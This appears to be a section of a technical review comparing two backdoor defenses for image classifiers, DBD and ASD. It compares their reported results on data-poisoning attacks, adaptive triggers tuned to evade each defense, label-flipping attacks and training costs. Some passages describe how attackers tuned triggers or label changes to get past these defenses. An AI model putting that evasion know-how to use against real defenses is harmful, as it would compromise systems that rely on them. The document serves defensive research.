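### Blended on ImageNet: 0.16% or 100%

The two papers disagree most about how well DBD resists the Blended attack on a 30-class subset of ImageNet. Huang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.16%, while Gao and colleagues report 100%. They report similar clean accuracy, at 81.63% and 82.3% respectively.

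Both papers use ResNet-18, a 5% poisoning rate and a random noise pattern mixed in at a strength of 0.1. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 95.57% of the time in one paper and 99.5% in the other. The researchers probably used different noise patterns. They probably also used different images, because each group picked its own 30 classes at random and the training sets differ in size (38,939 and 38,859 images).

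DBD's results against Blended on other datasets help test the possible causes. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then attack success rate. Both papers use 30 people from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs.

| Dataset | Blended pattern | Huang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hello Kitty | 92.18 / 1.73 | 91.7 / 0.7 |
| GTSRB | Hello Kitty | – | 91.5 / 99.9 |
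| ImageNet subset | Random noise | 81.63 / 0.16 | 82.3 / 100 |
| VGGFace2 subset | Random noise | 93.29 / 0.09 | 91.5 / 0.7 |

The type of trigger pattern can't fully explain why the results disagree. Gao and colleagues found that DBD stopped attacks using a Hello Kitty trigger on CIFAR-10 but not on GTSRB, and attacks using a random-noise trigger on face images but not on ImageNet.

Longer self-supervised training could matter, but it can't be a sufficient cause either. Gao and colleagues trained SimCLR for 1,000 epochs instead of 100, which gave the features more time to pick up a pattern that covers the whole image. But they also list 1,000 epochs for CIFAR-10 and VGGFace2, where DBD worked.

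Small classes may make the defense more fragile. In Gao and colleagues' ImageNet subset, a 5% poisoning rate means about 1,940 poisoned images, while an average class has about 1,300 images, so most images with the target label are poisoned. CIFAR-10 has 2,500 poisoned images and 5,000 real images of cats, the target class. But poisoned images also outnumber the images in an average class in the VGGFace2 subset and in Huang and colleagues' version of the ImageNet subset, and DBD worked on both.

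The most plausible explanation is that DBD has a tipping point and some of these differences pushed it past that point. Gao and colleagues tested DBD against six attacks on each of the four datasets. The attack success rate was at most 2.5% in 19 of the 24 cases and at least 99.9% in four. In the remaining case, WaNet on the ImageNet subset, it was 9.8%. The feedback described earlier would produce this pattern, so a slightly different first split could turn a success into a complete failure.

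To test this, one could run both versions several times on the same images, with 100 and 1,000 SimCLR epochs, and count the poisoned samples in the first trusted pool. Neither paper reports such a test. The 0.16% result is therefore good evidence that DBD can stop this attack, but not that it will do so on a new dataset.

The averages in the ASD paper hide this pattern. Gao and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 18.4% against DBD on the ImageNet subset, but DBD stopped four of the six attacks almost completely, mostly stopped WaNet and failed entirely against Blended.

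The two papers also report different success rates for WaNet on ImageNet before any defense is applied. With the noise mode on, the attack succeeded 31.72% of the time for Huang and colleagues and 98.9% of the time for Gao and colleagues, who list the same warping settings. The two implementations must differ in some way that neither paper describes.

### How much accuracy DBD costs

Huang and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that DBD loses less than 2% in accuracy on dirty-label attacks compared with an undefended network. The table shows the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

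| Dataset | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −2.51 | −1.96 | −3.09 |
| ImageNet subset | +0.76 | −0.44 | +1.07 |
| VGGFace2 subset | −1.78 | −0.06 | −2.09 |

The claim holds on the ImageNet subset. On CIFAR-10, it holds for Blended but not for BadNets or WaNet. It still fails for those two attacks if the accuracy loss is measured relative to the original accuracy, because the losses are then 2.6% and 3.3%. The average loss over the six CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results is about one percentage point, so Huang and colleagues may have meant an average.

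The gains on ImageNet are too small to be good evidence of improvement. The test set has only 1,500 images, so a measured accuracy of about 80% has a margin of error of roughly two points. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test images, the margin is about half a point, so the losses of 2.5 and 3.1 points are real for the networks tested.

The drop in clean accuracy is larger on traffic signs. Gao and colleagues measured an average clean accuracy of 90.8% for DBD on GTSRB, compared with 97.4% without a defense and 97.0% for ASD. The DBD paper did not include this dataset.

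Gao and colleagues report the opposite for ASD on the ImageNet subset, where it was 2.7 points more accurate than undefended networks on average. ASD was at least as accurate under all six attacks, so the gain is probably not just noise. But it doesn't show that removing poison improves accuracy, because the training also differed. The undefended networks had 90 epochs of ordinary training, while ASD had 120 epochs with MixMatch, which also blends images and averages predictions. A fairer comparison would train both networks with MixMatch.

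### Tuning the rival defenses

Both papers say they tuned several rival defenses for each attack and reported the best results, but the results still vary a lot. Both tuned NAD on the same type of network, using 5% of the training data as clean images. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | NAD, Huang and colleagues | NAD, Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
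| BadNets | 90.47 / 1.20 | 88.2 / 4.6 |
| Blended | 89.72 / 1.51 | 85.8 / 3.4 |
| WaNet | 91.83 / 9.49 | 71.3 / 6.7 |
| Label-consistent | 93.04 / 3.95 | 86.4 / 9.5 |

Under WaNet, the ASD and DBD papers report clean accuracies for NAD that differ by more than 20 points. NAD appears to ruin the classifier in the ASD paper's results, but in the DBD paper's it appears to be a fairly good defense that doesn't fully stop the attack.

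"Best" can also mean different things. Huang and colleagues say they chose the setting that maximized clean accuracy minus attack success rate. By that rule, they should have chosen a setting for WaNet on CIFAR-10 with 88.08% accuracy and 3.58% attack success, for a score of 84.5. They instead reported the setting in the table above, which scores 82.3.

One of Gao and colleagues' best results for NAD, against the label-consistent attack on GTSRB, comes from a network with a clean accuracy of 3.3%, not much better than guessing among 43 classes. Without this result, NAD's average accuracy on GTSRB would be 95.9% instead of 80.5%.

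Tuning can also make a defense look better than it would be in practice. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues got the following results for Fine-Pruning:

| Share of neurons removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94.2 | 100 |
| 80% | 93.9 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 94.2 | 100 |

The main table gives the result for 80%. A defender without the trigger would see only the clean accuracy, which is nearly the same in all three rows.

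DBD and ASD have an advantage here because they use mostly fixed settings. BackdoorBench's fixed settings are closer to what a defender could do, but they can understate how well a defense works if its default values suit only one dataset. For a defense that needs tuning, a tuned score is best treated as an upper limit on what a defender could achieve.

### Attacks that hardly worked

A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defense works if the attack would have failed anyway. When Gao and colleagues tested ASD against the label-consistent attack on MobileNet and DenseNet-121, the attack succeeded 2.4% and 1.4% of the time, but without a defense it succeeded only 7.2% and 2.3% of the time. On the ImageNet subset, the attack's success rate without a defense was 42.8%, so reducing it to zero was easier than in the CIFAR-10 test.

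BackdoorBench reports that BadNets, WaNet, the label-consistent attack and the sample-specific attack could not reliably plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3. Wu and colleagues trained every network without refinements such as random crops, and EfficientNet-B3 classified only 64.69% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Readers need the undefended result to interpret any defense's scores on such a network, because the attack may fail even without a defense.

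### Training time

Gao and colleagues report that DBD takes 45,850 seconds (almost 13 hours) on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card, compared with 9,990 seconds for ASD and 3,200 for ABL. DBD appears to take 4.6 times as long as ASD on CIFAR-10 and 8.3 times as long on the ImageNet subset.

Much of the difference comes from the extra SimCLR training. The first stage of DBD accounts for 30,000 of the 45,850 seconds, or 30 seconds for each of 1,000 epochs. With the 100 epochs that Huang and colleagues used, it would take 3,000 seconds:

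$$3{,}000 + 80 + 15{,}770 = 18{,}850 \text{ seconds}$$

This is 1.9 times ASD's time. The 900 extra epochs did not improve results on CIFAR-10, where the two versions of DBD have almost the same clean accuracy.

The ImageNet comparison seems to contain another error. It lists 42,750 seconds for DBD's final stage, while ASD takes 225 seconds to run one epoch of MixMatch on the same images. The first number is exactly 190 times the second, and 190 is the number of epochs DBD uses on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues used 80 epochs, and Gao and colleagues list 90 in their own settings. The published time therefore probably assumes the wrong number of epochs. The table corrects both numbers, with all times in seconds.

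| Dataset | ABL | ASD | DBD as published | DBD with the shorter training | Corrected DBD time relative to ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,200 | 9,990 | 45,850 | 18,850 | 1.9 |
| GTSRB | 2,275 | 8,210 | 38,637 | 17,937 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet subset | 3,855 | 27,030 | 223,100 | 36,350 | 1.3 |

The CIFAR-10 ratio may be somewhat too low. Huang and colleagues estimate that SimCLR takes about four times as long as ordinary training. Gao and colleagues measured about 35 seconds for an ordinary ABL epoch on CIFAR-10, so a SimCLR epoch should take about 140 seconds, not 30. DBD would then need about 29,850 seconds in total, three times as long as ASD. On the ImageNet subset, the measured times of 180 seconds for a SimCLR epoch and 42 for an ordinary one fit the estimate well.

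ASD's reported time may also be too low. Its last stage uses meta-split, yet on all three datasets an epoch in that stage takes only about one second longer than an earlier one. Meta-split's extra epoch of training should take much longer than that. If the published times leave out this extra epoch, ASD's total on CIFAR-10 could rise by up to about 1,000 seconds, which wouldn't change the order.

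A modified version of DBD could run faster than ASD. Gao and colleagues found that meta-split shortens DBD's final stage from 190 epochs to 25. With 100 epochs of SimCLR at the measured speed, the whole defense would take a little over 5,000 seconds on CIFAR-10, about half of ASD's time, and would need no seed images. With the slower SimCLR estimate, it would take about 16,000 seconds. Gao and colleagues tested meta-split only with longer SimCLR training, so it isn't certain that the defense would work with 100 epochs.

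ABL is the fastest for a single run, but Gao and colleagues tried six values of one of its settings for each attack. Six full runs would take 19,200 seconds on CIFAR-10, nearly twice as long as ASD takes.

HARVEY may also be faster than ASD. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY takes 1.8 times as long as ordinary training, while ASD would take about 2.9 times as long if that ordinary training lasted 100 epochs, as HARVEY's final stage does.

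## Informed attackers and difficult datasets

The attacks in those comparisons all predate DBD and ASD, so they weren't designed to get past a defense that discards labels. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defense to target the assumption it depends on. The DBD and ASD papers each test their own defense against adaptive attacks, and both defenses pass.

### Triggers tuned against each defense

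DBD needs features that don't respond strongly to the trigger, so Huang and colleagues tuned a trigger to pull poisoned images together in feature space and away from the center of every class. If this worked, DBD would probably keep the poisoned samples' labels. The attacker in this test has all the clean training images, knows the network's structure and may replace the entire picture with the trigger. Huang and colleagues allowed such a conspicuous trigger because making images cluster this way is very hard in self-supervised learning.

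Gao and colleagues designed two attacks on ASD. The first targets meta-split, which treats the samples whose loss falls least during an extra epoch of training as clean. They tuned the trigger so that poisoned samples have small gradients in a clean network. Training on these samples would hardly change the network, so their loss would hardly fall. The second attack targets the guessed labels. It moves the average features of the poisoned images close to those of the target class, so that the network might guess "cat" for them even after ASD has discarded their labels.

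The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, on CIFAR-10.

| Aim of the attack | No defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Give poisoned images a cluster of their own (DBD) | 94.96 / 99.70 | 93.21 / 1.02 |
| Hide the difference in loss reduction (ASD) | 94.8 / 99.8 | 93.6 / 1.4 |
| Bring poisoned images close to the target class (ASD) | 94.9 / 99.9 | 93.7 / 1.5 |

Both groups give the same explanation for these results. The attacker has to tune the trigger on a substitute network, because the defender hasn't trained the real one yet. The defender then starts from new random weights, and a trigger that worked on the substitute may not work on the new network. Gao and colleagues add that ASD keeps changing its two pools during training, so the trigger would have to work on many versions of the network.

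### A trigger that did transfer, or didn't need to

Gao and colleagues also ran their first attack against ABL and DBD at four trigger strengths. A trigger's strength is the maximum amount it may change any pixel, measured in brightness levels out of 255.

| Trigger strength | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.1 / 0.8 | 90.4 / 0.2 | 93.2 / 1.1 |
| 8 | 71.6 / 99.7 | 91.2 / 0.7 | 93.5 / 1.3 |
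| 16 | 75.1 / 99.8 | 90.4 / 0.8 | 92.8 / 0.9 |
| 32 | 86.7 / 99.4 | 91.7 / 99.9 | 93.3 / 1.2 |

DBD stopped the three weaker triggers and failed completely against the strongest, with no loss of clean accuracy to warn the defender. ASD stayed near 1% throughout. (Its 1.2% at strength 32 is slightly different from the 1.4% in the paper's main text, presumably because they come from separate runs.)

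Poor transfer is a less convincing explanation here, because DBD and ABL also train from new random weights, yet a trigger tuned on a substitute network defeated both. Either the tuning carried over, or a strong pattern across the whole image can beat DBD without any tuning. The paper doesn't report a test of an untuned pattern of the same strength, which would have distinguished the two. The second explanation is quite possible, since the untuned Blended attack defeated DBD on two other datasets in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

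It is also odd that Huang and colleagues' trigger failed even though it had no strength limit. They trained SimCLR for 100 epochs, while Gao and colleagues trained it for 1,000. This difference may matter, but the two triggers also had different aims.

### How much a self-designed test can establish

An attack may fail because the defense is strong or because the attack is weak, and neither paper rules out a weak attack.

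Huang and colleagues don't report whether their trigger clustered the poisoned images on the attacker's own network. If it didn't, the attack had already failed before any transfer to another network. The 99.70% success rate without a defense doesn't show that the images clustered, because ordinary training can learn almost any consistent pattern.

The first attack on ASD, as described in the text, is meant to lower the gradients of poisoned samples and raise those of clean samples. The formula has a term for each, but as printed, the trigger doesn't appear in the term for clean samples, so tuning the trigger can only lower the gradients of poisoned samples.

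The substitute networks were also simpler than the defenses. Gao and colleagues tried substitutes trained with a supervised loss and with a semi-supervised loss, and attack success against ASD stayed below 5% in both cases. But an attacker who has the dataset and knows the defense could run the whole defense privately and test triggers on the resulting model. Testing against such an attacker would be much more informative.

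Newer papers still report this kind of test. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defense that learns poisoned and clean samples through separate branches of a network. The adaptive attack it tests tries to make the features of poisoned and clean samples alike, and the defense lowers attack success from 80.84% to 1.90%. The paper again attributes the attack's failure to poor transfer. These results show that a few particular attacks fail, but are weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

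### Tests by other researchers

People who invent attacks have the opposite incentive, since a high success rate makes their work look better. *LADDER* (2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for triggers that meet several goals at once. Against ASD with its default settings on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 25.0% of the time. DBD stopped the attack but lost roughly 12% in clean accuracy. DBD doesn't prune anything, so the paper is wrong to credit its "fine-pruning process" for stopping the attack.

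LADDER's 25% success rate against ASD is low for a backdoor, but many times higher than the rates in ASD's own adaptive tests, even though LADDER was not tuned against ASD.

In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) propose a rival defense that trains only on images that a network remains uncertain about over many epochs. They found ASD robust against a range of attacks but less so against WaNet and A-Blend, a version of Blended designed to keep poisoned samples from standing out in a network's features. A-Blend is adaptive, but it targets filters such as Activation Clustering rather than ASD's rules for choosing its pools, so it doesn't fill the gap left by the self-designed tests.

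### Very few poisoned samples, or very many

ASD's attack success rate stayed below 4% at every poisoning rate that Gao and colleagues tried, and clean accuracy was always above 92%.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 15% | 7,500 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
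| 20% | 10,000 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Meta-split works less well at a low poisoning rate because the copied network needs enough poisoned samples to learn the trigger in one epoch. The effect is similarly small for the label-consistent attack. With 300 poisoned images (0.6% of the dataset) and perturbations limited to 16 brightness levels, the attack succeeded against ASD 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% at a poisoning rate of 2.5%.

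DBD doesn't depend on a network learning the trigger, and it shows no such weakness. Huang and colleagues ran the same attack with 300 images. With perturbations of up to 16 levels, the attack succeeded 0.46% of the time against DBD and 92.20% of the time without a defense. With perturbations of up to 32 levels, the rates were 0.15% and 97.69%.

High poisoning rates weaken a different assumption, that most images of the same kind have correct labels. At a 20% rate, an attacker who takes 10,000 images evenly from the nine other classes relabels about 1,110 of the 5,000 trucks as "cat". If DBD's features ignore the trigger, the final layer should give each truck a probability of about 22% for "cat" and 78% for "truck". The wrong labels still have the higher loss, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that DBD works at poisoning rates up to 20%.

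But the poisoning rate for the whole dataset is a poor measure of this strain. If all 2,500 poisoned images in a 5% attack were trucks, half of the trucks would have the label "cat", and the loss could no longer be used to tell which half was mislabeled. Such an attack would be easier to notice, because the network would probably misclassify many ordinary trucks. In both papers, the poisoned images come from many classes.

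### More than one target label

An all-to-all attack, which moves each triggered image to the next class, spreads the wrong labels over the whole dataset, so no single class fills up with poison. Gao and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with input-aware triggers:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 89.6 |
| ABL | 86.3 | 2.7 |
| DBD | 91.6 | 0.2 |
| ASD | 91.7 | 3.6 |

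DBD's result is surprising, because the input-aware attack with a single target label succeeded against it every time. The likely reason is that DBD's final layer only adds up evidence for each class. Suppose the frozen features respond to the trigger in the same way in every image. The trigger then adds a fixed amount $b_c$ to the score of each class $c$. If the true class $i$ normally leads the next class by $m_i$, the attack needs

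$$b_{i+1} - b_i > m_i$$

for all ten classes, with the last class followed by the first. Adding up the ten conditions gives zero on the left, since every $b_c$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right side is positive, so the conditions can't all hold. The final layer can learn "trigger means cat", but it can't learn "trigger means the next class". This also supports the earlier suspicion that DBD fails against the single-target version because its frozen features respond to the trigger.

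ASD did slightly worse here than against the single-target version, where attack success was 1.3%. In one epoch, its copied network has to learn a rule that is harder because it depends on both the trigger and the object in the picture.

### Attacks that change only the labels

An attacker who can't alter any images can still plant a backdoor by changing labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies FLIP, an attack that chooses which labels to change so that training on them imitates training on an ordinary poisoned dataset. On CIFAR-10, changing 1,500 labels (3%) made a ResNet-32 classify 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as "deer", even though the trigger never appeared in the training data.

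Dey and Islam don't test DBD or ASD, but they do test the idea behind DBD, that it is easier to check labels with features that never learned from them. They scored each image by how many of its nearest neighbors had a different label, and changed only the features used to find those neighbors. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These results are for an attack that turns dogs into cats:

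| Features from | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A network trained on the attacker's labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public network trained without labels | 0.967 |
| The first network, trained on correct labels instead | 0.995 |

This is good evidence for DBD's approach, but DBD's own features would probably do worse because DBD trains SimCLR only on the dataset it has to clean. DINOv2 learned its features from a huge collection of web images, and a nearest-neighbor classifier using them reaches 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

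Dey and Islam then used DINOv2 features to find the images whose labels fitted worst, deleted them, and retrained the network. They removed about 3,000 images for the truck-to-deer attack and 2,700 for the dog-to-cat attack. The success rates below count only triggered images of the source class.

| Attack | No defense | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| Car to truck | 99.4 | 24.6 |
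| Cat to dog | 94.4 | 24.4 |
| Dog to cat | 94.7 | 24.3 |

The attack partly survives when the two classes look alike. For 265 of the dogs, at least half of the nearest neighbors are cats, so the label "cat" looks correct. No truck has that many deer as neighbors. A network without the backdoor also labels 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, so the attack does not account for all of the remaining 24.3%.

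DBD would face the same difficulty with similar classes. The wrong labels in the dog-to-cat attack are also concentrated in one class, since 1,416 of the 1,500 changes are to images of dogs, or 28% of the dogs in the dataset. In the BadNets example, only about 5% of any class had a wrong label. DBD would still have one advantage over deletion, because it would keep the dogs as unlabeled images and could relearn their true class.

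The attack may be more damaging to defenses that look for samples a network learns quickly. Even after full training, the changed labels tended to have higher loss than correct ones (AUROC 0.893 for truck to deer and 0.757 for dog to cat), whereas ordinary poisoned samples tend to have lower loss. ABL, DLP and HARVEY would therefore search the wrong end of the ranking. Meta-split could do even worse, since it would mistake the changed labels for hard clean samples and add them to the trusted pool. These predictions would need a direct test to confirm them.

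### When the attacker has the defender's features

Dey and Islam also gave the attacker the defender's encoder and scoring code, so the attacker could choose label changes that would look normal in the audit. When the attacker tried to evade the method used for the deletions above, that method found only 1.4% of the changed labels in the dog-to-cat attack, while the simpler neighbor check found 58.5% of them.

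Hiding made the attack much weaker, though. It now succeeded only 14% to 24% of the time after deletion, and only four to five percentage points more often without any defense.

Here the attacker doesn't need a substitute network, because DINOv2 is public and the defender doesn't retrain it. Replacing SimCLR with a public encoder would speed up DBD, since the encoder took only 8% of the time of one ordinary training run. But DBD would lose whatever protection it gets from training its own features.

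### Ordinary labeling mistakes

Real datasets contain accidental labeling errors. The DBD and ASD papers don't test the effect of these errors, which should differ greatly between the two methods' ranking rules.

DBD treats a mislabeled image much like a poisoned one and correctly discards its label. The main drawback is that mislabeled images take up places in the suspicious pool, but the pool has ample room because it holds half of the dataset.

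Meta-split would probably do the reverse. A truck accidentally labeled "cat" has no trigger, so the copied network can't learn its label from other samples. In the invented example used earlier, the probability of such a label might rise from 0.02 to 0.03, which lowers the loss by only 0.08. That is a smaller drop than for any of the three images in that example, so ASD would add the mislabeled truck to the trusted pool first. If 10% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong and all of them entered the trusted pool, they would make up 20% of it. These errors would mainly threaten clean accuracy rather than create a backdoor. The prediction is easy to test by adding random label errors to a poisoned dataset.

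### Uneven and numerous classes

Both defenses eventually use the labels of only the lowest-scoring half of the whole dataset, with no minimum for any class. This assumes that every class has enough low-scoring images. A rare class is harder to learn, so it may lose most of its labels, and overall accuracy would barely fall.

GTSRB offers some indirect evidence about class imbalance, because its 43 classes range from about 200 to more than 2,000 training images. ASD lost almost no clean accuracy there, so this much imbalance doesn't seem to hurt it badly, but DBD lost 6.6 points. DBD may have discarded too many labels from rare signs. SimCLR could also be the cause, since its random flips train the network to treat left and right arrows as the same. Accuracy for each class would help distinguish these explanations.

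ASD's early quotas are also poorly suited to small classes. By epoch 60, it treats 120 labels per class as clean, regardless of the network's confidence in them. In a class with 200 images, that is more than half the labels.

At a given poisoning rate, a dataset with more classes can have a larger share of its target class poisoned. The full ImageNet dataset has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, or roughly 1,300 per class. A poisoning rate of 0.1% would add nearly 1,300 poisoned images to the target class, so half of the images with that label would be poisoned. At 5%, the share would be 98%. ASD's first stage would have to identify the images that really belong to the class after seeing ten verified examples. At ten per class, it would also need 10,000 seed images in total, the same number that Gao and colleagues criticize in earlier defenses.

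Both papers used 30-class subsets of ImageNet because of limited computing resources. If ASD's running time grows in proportion to the number of images, its published time implies that the full dataset would take about ten days on one graphics card, so a test would be slow but feasible.

The HARVEY paper comes closer to this setting. Zhao and Wressnegger tested DBD on Tiny-ImageNet, with 10,000 poisoned images and only 500 real ones in the target class. They report that none of the four rival defenses they tested, including DBD, resisted every attack. That result also covers smaller datasets, so it doesn't show how much the number of classes contributed to the failures.
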